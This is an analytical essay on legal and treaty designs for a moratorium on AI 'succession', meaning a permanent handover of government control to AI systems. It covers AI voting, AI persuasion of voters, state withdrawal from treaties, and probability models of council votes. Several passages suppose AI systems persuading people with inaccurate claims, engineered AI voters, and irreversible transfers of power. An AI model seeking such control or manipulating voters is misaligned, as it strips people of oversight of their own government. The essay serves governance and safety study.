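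Even if copying were under control, a designer could build voters who favoured succession. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI system's informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, and the same doubt applies to its vote. Parents, schools and churches shape human voters too, but children often rebel, and no parent can raise ten million children with the same opinion. AI votes to keep the ban would be just as suspect, because a developer that trained its systems to defer to humans would probably get voters who wanted humans to stay in charge, whether or not that was best.

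### The case for letting only humans vote

Humans would bear most of the loss from a bad succession, which is the main reason to leave the decision to them.

There is also no agreed way to tell which AI systems have interests. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. An election official deciding which systems to register would have no better evidence. Wrongly excluding conscious systems would be an injustice, but a later law could include them. The ban could end permanently if the official registered millions of systems that felt nothing and they voted against it.

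The obvious objection to a human vote is that humans would be judging their own case. Courts normally avoid this by bringing in a judge with no stake in the outcome. Here the only alternative to humans is AI systems, which would also have a stake.

If AI systems are excluded from the vote because no test can show which of them have interests, that reason lapses once such a test exists. Each review should therefore consider whether researchers can now identify AI systems with interests, and whether those systems could vote without their makers controlling the result. Any extension of the vote to AI systems should follow the same procedure as lifting the ban.

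### Laws that already exclude AI systems

Some American states have already denied AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states since 2022, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Tennessee's bill became law on 28 April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*). Its sponsors had cited attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems as candidates for public office (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

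Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) explains that Idaho and Utah prohibit granting personhood to AI systems, whereas North Dakota only excludes them from its general definition of "person". Tennessee's law also excludes them by definition. Utah's law goes furthest because its prohibition applies to both the courts and the legislature itself (Utah Code, *Legal Personhood*, 2024). A later legislature could presumably still repeal the statute by an ordinary vote and then grant personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

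None of these laws appears to have an expiry date or a review clause. The texts of the Idaho, Utah and North Dakota laws contain neither. The Regulatory Review found neither in the laws and bills of nine states, including the Tennessee bill, which it listed as pending.

These laws don't prevent succession. AI Frontiers notes that the laws leave open whether AI systems that aren't legal persons could run a corporation, which is a legal person. A state could therefore let AI systems take over its economy while refusing to consider whether they could be harmed. A moratorium on succession should instead limit AI systems' control and leave the question of their interests open.

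AI Frontiers suggests a narrower law that would ban only AI voting, which would suit a moratorium better. The Regulatory Review recommends a ten-year sunset for personhood laws, or at least a compulsory legislative review if a body such as the US National Academies reports that scientific understanding of AI minds has materially changed. For a ban on AI voting, the compulsory review is safer, because if a deadlock caused the ban to expire, newly registered AI voters might help to lift the moratorium before legislators could restore the voting ban.

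### Human voters and the world they are used to

Human voters may want to keep the ban simply because human control is what they know. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a check for this kind of bias, which they apply to raising human intelligence. People who think it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something should explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, they may just prefer what already exists.

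We could apply the test to the ban by considering the share of public decisions that AI systems make. Someone who objects to any increase should say whether a decrease would be an improvement. If they reject that too, they need a reason to think today's share is best. Bostrom and Ord accept that good reasons can include risk and the burden of changing over. Succession can't be undone, which is an especially strong reason, but it doesn't explain opposition to small transfers of power that people could easily reverse.

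Bostrom and Ord also describe a version that starts from the opposite situation. Suppose AI systems had governed well for a century and someone proposed returning control to humans permanently. A voter who would refuse, but who also wants humans to stay in charge today, might be attached to whatever arrangement is in place. This comparison is unfair in one respect because the imagined AI government has a century of good results and no real one does. A fairer version would assume that people knew as little about their AI rulers as researchers now know about possible successors. Many voters would then want control back immediately, so opposition to succession can't be dismissed as habit. A citizens' assembly could discuss both versions before it voted.

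The effect Hanson worries about in people who grow up under a ban is harder to test for, because everyone voting might share the same assumptions. The law could also discourage the research that might change their minds. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from spending money to advocate gun control. Congress didn't ban research on gun violence, but according to The Regulatory Review, funding for that research fell by 96 per cent and the shortage lasted 24 years. Scientists under a succession ban might likewise avoid studying whether AI systems could govern well. The law should guarantee funding for such research, through grants that the agency enforcing the ban doesn't control.

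The Swiss men who gave women the vote in national elections in 1971 had grown up in a country where only men could vote in them. But they could see that women in neighbouring countries had voted for decades without disaster. If a ban on AI succession covered the whole world, voters would have no other country's example to learn from.

### What persuasive AI could do to the vote

AI could still strongly influence a human-only electorate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking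 to an AI system or a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

On a 100-point scale, the AI systems shifted opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. They beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

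In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had been coached on their methods. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

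A referendum on succession would differ from these experiments. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most of them probably cared less about the policies than they would about the end of human control. But if voters were 60 to 40 against lifting the ban, only one in six opponents would have to change sides to produce a tie.

AI persuasion could also work in favour of the ban. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models can decide which positions the models promote. A developer who feared public anger could have its chatbots defend human control to everyone who asked. Some of the persuasion might also be legitimate, because if succession would be good, an AI system could change people's minds by giving them accurate reasons. A blanket ban on AI campaigning would prevent legitimate persuasion as well.

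When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This supports requiring two votes several years apart, since most of the effect of a single conversation before the first vote should have worn off by the second. But campaigners could repeat the conversation, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it.

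The law could limit the length and speed of chatbots' messages during a campaign, but this would be difficult to enforce because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. Protecting a citizens' assembly would be much easier. Its hundred members could meet in person, question human witnesses, have researchers check both sides' claims, and publish their reasons before everyone else voted.

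## Withdrawal by a single state

Japan could never get the three-quarters majority it needed to end the moratorium on commercial whaling. It left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. The moratorium survived because Japan hunted only in its own waters and the other members still had to comply.

If one state can leave a succession treaty and bring about succession for everyone, that state can in effect lift the ban alone, whatever threshold the amendment clause sets. Suppose the council's nine members are states, each able to leave and start a succession alone, and each with a 0.7 chance of judging correctly. If succession would be bad, the chance that at least one state leaves is 96.0 per cent (1 − 0.7⁹), compared with a 2.5 per cent chance of a wrong decision under the six-vote rule. Even if each state is right 99 per cent of the time,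 the chance that at least one leaves is 8.6 per cent for a single decision.

It is uncertain whether one state could do this. A small country that handed its ministries to AI might end self-government only for its own citizens. A powerful one could affect other countries too, if AI-run industry and weapons let it dominate its neighbours, or if rivals also gave up control for fear of falling behind. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think a halt to superintelligence must cover every country for a similar reason. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

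*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examines withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and finds that one member's exit generally doesn't affect whether an international organisation survives, though the risk of its death rises with the share of members leaving. An AI succession treaty might likewise keep its offices and budget after one state leaves, even if that departure has made the treaty pointless.

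### The law on leaving

The general rules for leaving a treaty are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer counts thirteen articles on how states may end or leave a treaty that doesn't set its own rules. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent (FCDO, 1980). If the treaty doesn't mention leaving, Article 56 says a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

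For a drafter who wanted to prevent exits, explicitly prohibiting withdrawal would be safer than omitting a withdrawal clause. Without the prohibition, a government might argue that a moratorium implies a right to leave because it is temporary.

Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well established in customary law but available only in exceptional circumstances. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that legal scholars disagree about whether the rule is valid and how it applies in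 practice.

Finke thinks Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But anyone negotiating such an agreement would foresee that. They would also foresee that succession might turn out to be good, since a moratorium exists to give people time to find out whether it is.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to terminate a 1977 treaty on damming the Danube. Hungary had relied partly on advances in environmental knowledge. The court answered that these advances were not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses for taking them into account. A moratorium's reviews and lifting conditions would weaken an Article 62 claim in the same way.

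Article 60 also lets any party suspend the treaty for itself if another party commits a serious breach that radically changes every party's position. A breach of a succession ban probably would, so one violator could give all the other members a legal reason to stop complying. A treaty can set its own rules on breach, so the drafter could allow sanctions against the violator while requiring everyone else to keep observing the ban.

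### Extraordinary events

Many arms-control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state usually has to explain what happened, but Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that these treaties generally let it judge for itself whether the events meet the test. The clause therefore makes a government give reasons and wait, but doesn't stop it from leaving.

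Under a succession ban, a government could cite almost any advance in AI as grounds for withdrawal. It might point to a rival's new data centre, or to evidence that conscious AI systems were suffering under human control. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a departing state that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war ends. This rule would be worth copying, because a government would be most tempted to give AI systems permanent command of its forces during a war.

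### What happened when states left

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American diplomats used the three-month notice period to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, blaming American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that it needed to wait only the one remaining day of the notice period. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

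According to Finke, many members don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and the United States says North Korea is violating the treaty. North Korea still has its weapons despite this legal dispute. Article 68 of the convention on treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but doesn't mention pausing the notice period and using the remainder ten years later. A succession treaty should say that any new attempt to leave restarts the full notice period.

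The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972, under the treaty's rules. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and hostile states and that the world had changed since the Cold War. The treaty had only two sides, so it ended when the United States left. The next day, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction agreement that had never come into force.

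The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own participation. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. The treaty allowed research on such missiles, and Congress had authorised it in 2017. Russia said it would hold back from deploying such missiles, then dropped that restraint in 2025.

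Notice in 1993 delayed withdrawal by nearly ten years, but in 2001 and 2019 it only postponed the effect of decisions that governments had already made. The American missile test also shows that a notice period, like the run-up to an expiry date, gives a state time to prepare. A state leaving a succession ban could end human control the day after its notice expired.

### How much notice treaties require

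The main study of exit clauses is *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). Helfer reports that 60 per cent of the 142 treaties in its random sample had such a clause. Human rights treaties almost always had one, but more than half of the security treaties didn't. The usual notice period was twelve or six months. Most of the sampled treaties had only two parties, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in agreements among many states. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) finds withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of another sample.

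Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties where members had a strong incentive to break the rules while others complied. They also found longer waiting periods, during which no member may leave, where governments needed to bind themselves against later changes of mind. A succession ban has both problems, which is a reason to give it long notice and waiting periods.

The Paris Agreement on climate change requires a three-year waiting period and then a year's notice before a state can leave. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden rejoined within months, and Trump later withdrew again. If a country left a succession ban, its next president might take office after it had already handed over control, when rejoining would achieve nothing.

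Long notice periods don't seem to deter states from signing agreements. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, analysed 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. One possible reason is that long notice protects each member from the others leaving suddenly. States were also more likely to sign if they had previously accepted a similar clause. But most environmental agreements require governments to give up much less than a ban on AI succession might.

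Helfer found that only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties, or 3.5 per cent, had any withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. Those 191 treaties had 1,546 withdrawals in total. A threat to leave can still change a treaty. The United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to press for changes, and rejoined after getting some. A state that could bring about AI succession alone would have far more leverage, and might get changes without ever leaving.

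### Two proposals for AI

MIRI's draft superintelligence treaty, which has no end date, builds on the extraordinary events clause and requires twelve months' notice. During those months, the departing state must help the treaty's agency certify that it won't be able to develop dangerous AI after withdrawal. It must hand over its covered clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining members may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

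Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from his proposed cap on computing power. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is twelve months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four. Members should therefore be able to leave within four months, before the outsider catches up.

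Four months is shorter than the notice required by roughly 70 per cent of the 86 agreements Finke uses for comparison. He assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion, and that data centres won't become quicker to build. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

As a precedent for doing without one, he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War. No member could leave before the end of 1936, which kept the limits in place until then. But Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to leave at that first opportunity, and under the treaty's terms its notice ended the limits for everyone.

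MIRI's withdrawal terms protect the world from a state that leaves, whereas Finke's protect members from a state that never joined. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four months, an unrestricted outsider's systems could double three times while a member waited out MIRI's notice period, but only once under Finke's. Finke's terms would be much riskier in a succession treaty, however, because a state that hands over control for fear that a rival will do so first can't reverse that decision, while one that leaves a computing cap to keep up with a rival can stop again later.

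The obvious objection to MIRI's withdrawal clause is that it lets a state leave but not keep the chips it would need to act freely afterwards. A member can keep its chips under monitoring and use them to run permitted AI systems. A departing state loses its chips and remains exposed to enforcement, so it would usually be worse off outside the treaty. Governments might therefore doubt that the clause protects their sovereignty at all.

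International law allows duties to continue after a state leaves a treaty. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases a departing state from future obligations "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for twenty years after a member leaves. North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI's clause is meant to stop a state from leaving with the AI equivalent.

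Enforcing the clause would be harder. A small country might surrender its chips under pressure, but nobody could easily take them from the United States or China. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and both countries can veto that approval. If either refused to cooperate, the clause might do little more than give the rest of the world a year's warning.

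Giving up chips would also be a poor fit for a succession ban. MIRI wants to stop the development of more capable systems, and that development takes a lot of computing power. But succession could involve existing systems that run on the same chips as a country's hospitals and banks. Confiscating those chips would hurt the population, and a government might still keep enough of them to hand over control.

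A narrower clause could let a state give up its vote, its committee seats and its share of the budget while remaining subject to the ban on permanent transfers of control and the inspections needed to check compliance. Legally, at least, one state's departure would then not lift the ban. But a state would probably leave only to escape the ban, so the drafters should make clear before anyone signs that withdrawal would not allow this.

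### When states can't leave

Helfer warns that if leaving is too difficult, states may refuse to join, or may join and then break the rules when compliance becomes too burdensome. A state that never joins doesn't have to admit inspectors or give notice of anything. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them.

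An exit clause could make the world safer by persuading more states to join the moratorium. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten states could each bring about succession alone. With an exit clause, all ten join, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of leaving and bringing about succession, so the total risk is about 2.0 per cent a year. Without the clause, eight join, each with a 0.05 per cent chance a year of cheating successfully, and the two that stay out each have a 1 per cent chance of going ahead, so the total is about 2.4 per cent. If only one state stayed out, the total would fall to about 1.4 per cent, and the treaty without the clause would be safer.

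An easy exit doesn't prevent cheating. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice, but it stayed and broke the treaty in secret. Leaving would have alerted other countries, and membership helped hide its weapons program. A moratorium treaty would need inspections whether or not it allowed members to leave.

Drafters could also give worried governments alternatives to withdrawal. According to Koremenos, 19 per cent of the agreements in her sample have escape clauses, which let a state suspend some duties without quitting the treaty. A succession treaty could allow this for reporting rules or limits on reversible uses of AI, but not for the ban on permanent transfers. It could also let any member that claims extraordinary events have occurred call an emergency conference within thirty days. A government determined to bring about succession would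 gain little from such a meeting, but one that feared a rival's secret project could use it to demand an inspection.

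## Complete designs compared

Two published proposals come close to a complete set of rules for running and ending a ban on advanced AI. Both would restrict how developers train AI systems, so a drafter who wanted to use them against succession would have to keep the procedures but prohibit a permanent transfer of control instead.

### Two published designs

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has unlimited duration, so the ban continues if nobody acts. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, can amend it by consensus. The two can admit other members, though MIRI's *Summary* says the Council will consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of those two. Other countries have no vote, but they can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider. The Council must also send them its own proposed amendments with an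 explanation.

The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water gave its founders a veto over amendments without excluding the other members from the process. Under the text in Hansard (1963), a third of the members can demand a conference on any amendment, but it passes only with a majority of all members, including every original party (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union). In 1991 other members used this clause to hold a conference on banning underground tests as well. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and it never passed, but they had to defend their position in public. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the other members couldn't force the founders to do this.

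Scher and colleagues want a small Council so that changing the rules requires few governments to agree. Many governments would object. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between themselves, days after 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union had called for common standards and a possible UN body to check compliance. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that neither superpower signed that call. The objection is stronger for succession than for training limits, because Kenyans and Canadians would lose control of the future as completely as Americans, even though their governments had no vote.

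The draft makes technical changes easier than amendments because AI research keeps weakening any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system trained within a fixed limit after three years could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft restricts research to slow this down, and lets a technical body adjust the limits unless a Council member vetoes the change. The body's director-general can make urgent changes immediately, but they lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Similarly, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests lets members change some technical parts through a "simplified" process without formally amending the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

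A succession ban would need narrower emergency powers. Under the draft, an urgent change could loosen the limits, and thirty days would be long enough to hand over control permanently. The technical body can also exempt activities that its director-general considers safe. In a succession ban, that rule would let one official approve a transfer of control unless a Council member objected in time.

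The Council must hold a review conference every three years to assess whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), required one at least once a year. Neither proposal requires members to decide anything. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their ban, including a field of safety research with a years-long record of success and a globally monitored AI project. But these conditions appear in the treaty's accompanying explanation, not in its articles, so nobody would have a duty to check whether they had been met.

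Finke's agreement would run for five years, the time he allows for a new organisation to propose conditions for lifting the limits and for the members to approve them. If the members couldn't agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke doesn't specify what happens if they can't agree on that either, but he wants the agreement to end after five years, so the limits would presumably lapse.

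He assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, 33 governments in all. If each had an independent 98 per cent chance of accepting the conditions, the chance that all of them would is about 51 per cent. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. That would make deadlock less likely but bring back the objection to the two-state Council.

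New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how little an extension may achieve. It had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full five years shortly before the treaty was due to expire in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

Governments often find it easier to agree on more time than on rules. The UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on an autonomous weapons agreement to begin in 2026. In November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). No treaty restricted the weapons in the meantime, so delay suited the states building them. Under Finke's design, the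 limits would stay in force during an extension, so delay would suit the ban's supporters and give its opponents a reason to refuse the extension.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. If the bill passed and Congress never agreed on regulations, the pause would continue. The temporary pause could therefore outlast the permanent ban, which a later Congress could repeal by ordinary legislation.

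### Two constructed designs

The comparison also includes two invented designs, which nobody has proposed in this form. Both use the council of nine from the earlier examples.

The plain renewable sunset bans succession for ten years at a time. The ban ends unless five of the nine members vote to renew it, and nobody has to write a report first.

Under the duty to decide, the ban continues by default, but every ten years a commission hears both sides and the council must vote on whether to lift it. Lifting the ban takes eight votes the first time, seven the second and six after that. The threshold starts high because people know least at the start, and falls so that two or three determined members can't keep the ban in place forever. The law entrenches the duty and the thresholds, so the council can't change them by an ordinary vote.

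Suppose all four designs take effect in 2030, with the two published ones adapted to succession.

| Design | Dates | Agreement needed | If members do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Reviews in 2033, 2036 and every three years after that | The United States and China, to lift | The ban continues |
| Finke | 2035, or 2037 after an extension | All members, to adopt conditions or extend | The ban ends |
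| Renewable sunset (constructed) | 2040 and every ten years after that | Five of nine, to renew | The ban ends |
| Duty to decide (constructed) | 2040 and every ten years after that | Eight of nine in 2040, seven in 2050, six from 2060, to lift | The ban continues |

### If some successors would be good

Suppose that by 2044 researchers have strong evidence about one family of AI systems. These systems are very probably conscious, they live well, and they have returned every power people asked them to return. Most people who study the evidence conclude that succession by these systems would be good.

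Under the design by Scher and colleagues, the next review conference would meet in 2045, but the delegates wouldn't have to discuss lifting the ban. The United States and China could amend the treaty at any time, and they could lift the ban in a day if both were convinced. But if one of them doubted the evidence, or held out for a concession on trade, the ban would stay whatever the rest of the world thought. In this history, the design's main risk is a permanent default that favours humans.

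A pair of vetoes also protects less well than it seems to. If each government has a 0.7 chance of judging correctly, both members of the two-state Council would vote to lift the ban for a good succession 49 per cent of the time and for a bad one 9 per cent of the time. The council of nine, if it needs seven votes to lift the ban, would approve a good succession 46.3 per cent of the time and a bad one 0.4 per cent of the time. The two-state Council is about as likely as the council of nine to block a good succession, but about twenty times as likely to approve a bad one.

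Under Finke's design, the members would have had until 2035, nine years before the evidence arrived, to agree on conditions for lifting the ban, or until 2037 with an extension. If they had agreed, the ban could still be in force in 2044, and the evidence might meet the conditions. Finke would make the conditions cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. A succession ban would also need conditions on whether the successors were conscious and lived well. If the members had not agreed, the ban would have ended by 2037, and developers could have put whatever systems they had in charge. Worse successors might then already be in control when researchers identified good ones in 2044.

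The plain sunset would do well at first. If the council renews the ban in 2040, before anyone has the evidence, members who find it convincing could block renewal in 2050 with five of the nine seats, and the ban would end six years after the discovery. But the ban would end for every AI system, although the evidence concerned only one family. The council could avoid this by passing a narrower ban before the deadline, if its members agreed on the wording in time.

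The duty to decide would handle this history best. In 2040 the commission would have little to report, and eight votes to lift the ban would be very unlikely. In 2050 the council would need seven votes. If the new evidence had raised each member's chance of judging correctly to 0.9, the council would have a 94.7 per cent chance of lifting the ban. If that vote failed, the chance in 2060, when six votes would be enough, would be 99.2 per cent. The council would also vote on the particular systems that the commission had examined. The drawback is a delay of six or sixteen years, which hardly matters on Bostrom's reckoning, although people who hoped to live under the successors might mind a great deal.

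### If governments come under pressure to lift early

Suppose that in 2034 a state outside the treaty gives AI systems permanent command of its armed forces. Developers tell the treaty's members that any state that doesn't do the same will lose the next war. Nobody has learned anything new about whether such systems would make good successors.

People already use this kind of argument against a pause. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation to slow AI development but rejected stopping it, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted by Common Dreams. He was writing about building AI, but a general could make the same case for handing over command to an AI.

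The design by Scher and colleagues has no deadline for developers to exploit, but it risks hasty succession through a deal between two governments. If the United States and China mainly feared each other, either could veto an exemption that favoured its rival. If both feared the outside state, however, they could grant themselves an exemption without a waiting period, a published report or anyone else's vote. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their own field, where leaders might have to weigh the risk of somebody's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

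Finke's design would do worst, because the crisis would begin a year before the deadline. Anyone who wanted the ban to end would only have to prevent agreement on an extension, and one government out of 33 could do that. Finke himself warns that a fixed date gives lobbyists a moment to concentrate on. If the members did agree, they would face the same problem again in 2037.

Under the plain sunset, the renewal vote would still be six years away, and the panic might pass. If it didn't, and by 2040 fear had left each council member equally likely to vote either way, the chance that at least five would renew the ban would be exactly 50 per cent. Developers would also have had six years to prepare.

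If members voted at random in the same way, the ban would have a 98 per cent chance of staying in place in 2040 under the duty to decide, because lifting it would take eight votes. If the pressure lasted, the chance of lifting the ban would rise as the threshold fell, to 9.0 per cent in 2050 and 25.4 per cent in 2060.

A high threshold can't restrain a government that has stopped caring about the law. If a president believed the country would lose a war by 2036, waiting for a vote in 2040 would seem absurd, and the country might leave the treaty or break it. Members would have less reason to do either if the treaty allowed military uses of AI that human commanders could end at any moment.

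### Ten votes instead of one

The earlier table for the council of nine covered a single vote, but a council that votes every ten years votes ten times in a century. Suppose the votes are independent and each member has a 0.7 chance of judging correctly in each vote.

| Votes needed to lift | At least one wrongful lifting in ten votes, if succession would be bad | Never lifting in ten votes, if succession would be good |
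|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 64.7% | close to 0 |
| 6 of 9 | 22.6% | under 0.001% |
| 7 of 9 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.02% | 66% |

A threshold of seven of nine looked far too strict for one vote because it blocked more than half of good successions. Over ten votes, it almost never blocks one permanently, and the council would approve a good succession at about the second vote on average. A majority of five looked balanced for one vote, but over ten it probably lets a bad succession through. If the council mistakenly keeps the ban, it can correct the mistake at the next vote, but a mistaken decision to lift the ban may be final, so developers could lose nine votes and still get what they wanted by winning the tenth.

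The plain sunset also depends on five votes, so it has the same 64.7 per cent chance of ending the moratorium wrongfully over ten rounds of voting. If renewal required six votes, the chance would be 95.7 per cent.

Under the duty to decide, whose threshold falls from eight to seven to six, the chance of wrongly lifting the moratorium at least once in ten votes is 18.9 per cent. If the members' accuracy rises to 0.8 by 2060, when the threshold reaches six, the chance is 2.9 per cent. Any reduction in the threshold should therefore wait for the review finding proposed earlier.

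All these figures depend on the assumption that members' mistakes are independent from one vote to the next. If every later vote simply repeated the first, the error rates at seven of nine would be the same after ten votes as after one: 0.4 per cent for wrongly lifting the ban and 53.7 per cent for wrongly keeping it. Real votes would fall between these two extremes.

Repeating a decision helps only if something has changed that could correct the earlier mistake. Suppose the council rejected a good succession because a flawed study had concluded that the AI systems felt nothing. Nine new members who read the same study would probably reject it again, so the council needs a new study. If the evidence was sound but several members misread it, new members might be enough. Finke's two-year extension leaves little time for new evidence or new members, so many of the same officials would be looking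 at much the same evidence.

A rule that ignores earlier votes can also throw away information. Suppose nine successive councils, each with fresh members, vote 6–3 to keep the ban, and the tenth votes 7–2 to lift it. If lifting the ban takes seven votes, it ends, although members have cast 56 votes for keeping it and 34 for lifting it. The tenth council was probably wrong if all ten had equally good evidence, but it may well have been right if its evidence was much better. A council that lifts the ban should therefore have to explain what it knows that earlier councils didn't, and why that would have changed their minds.

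### Lifting the ban in stages

Members could also lift a ban a little at a time and watch what happens. Finke imagines gradually raising the limit on the computation developers may use, so governments could stop raising it if something went wrong. They could also lower it again, but that would not remove systems already trained, and their owners could have copied them many times. For this reason Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments have to control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them.

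Authority is easier to take back, at least in small amounts. A succession ban could first let AI systems decide welfare appeals, with human judges able to overturn any decision. It could then let them run one government agency, and later several. Each permission would expire after two years, a limit borrowed from Hamilton's rule. People would learn how well the systems govern and whether they give up small powers when asked.

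Several transfers of control to AI systems can be irreversible together even if each is reversible on its own. Suppose a country keeps 5,000 trained officials in reserve, and it would take 3,000 of them to resume running any one of ten ministries. If AI systems run all ten, people can take back any one ministry, but not two at the same time. An inspector who examined each ministry separately would report that all ten transfers were reversible.

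A practical test would be for humans to take back every AI-run ministry at once for one month each year and run them without help from the AI systems. If they couldn't keep pensions and hospitals going, the government would have to withdraw some of the AI systems' permissions until they could. This would be expensive, because the country would pay for officials it rarely used, and there would be pressure every year to cancel the exercise. It would also test only the humans' competence, not the AI systems' intentions.

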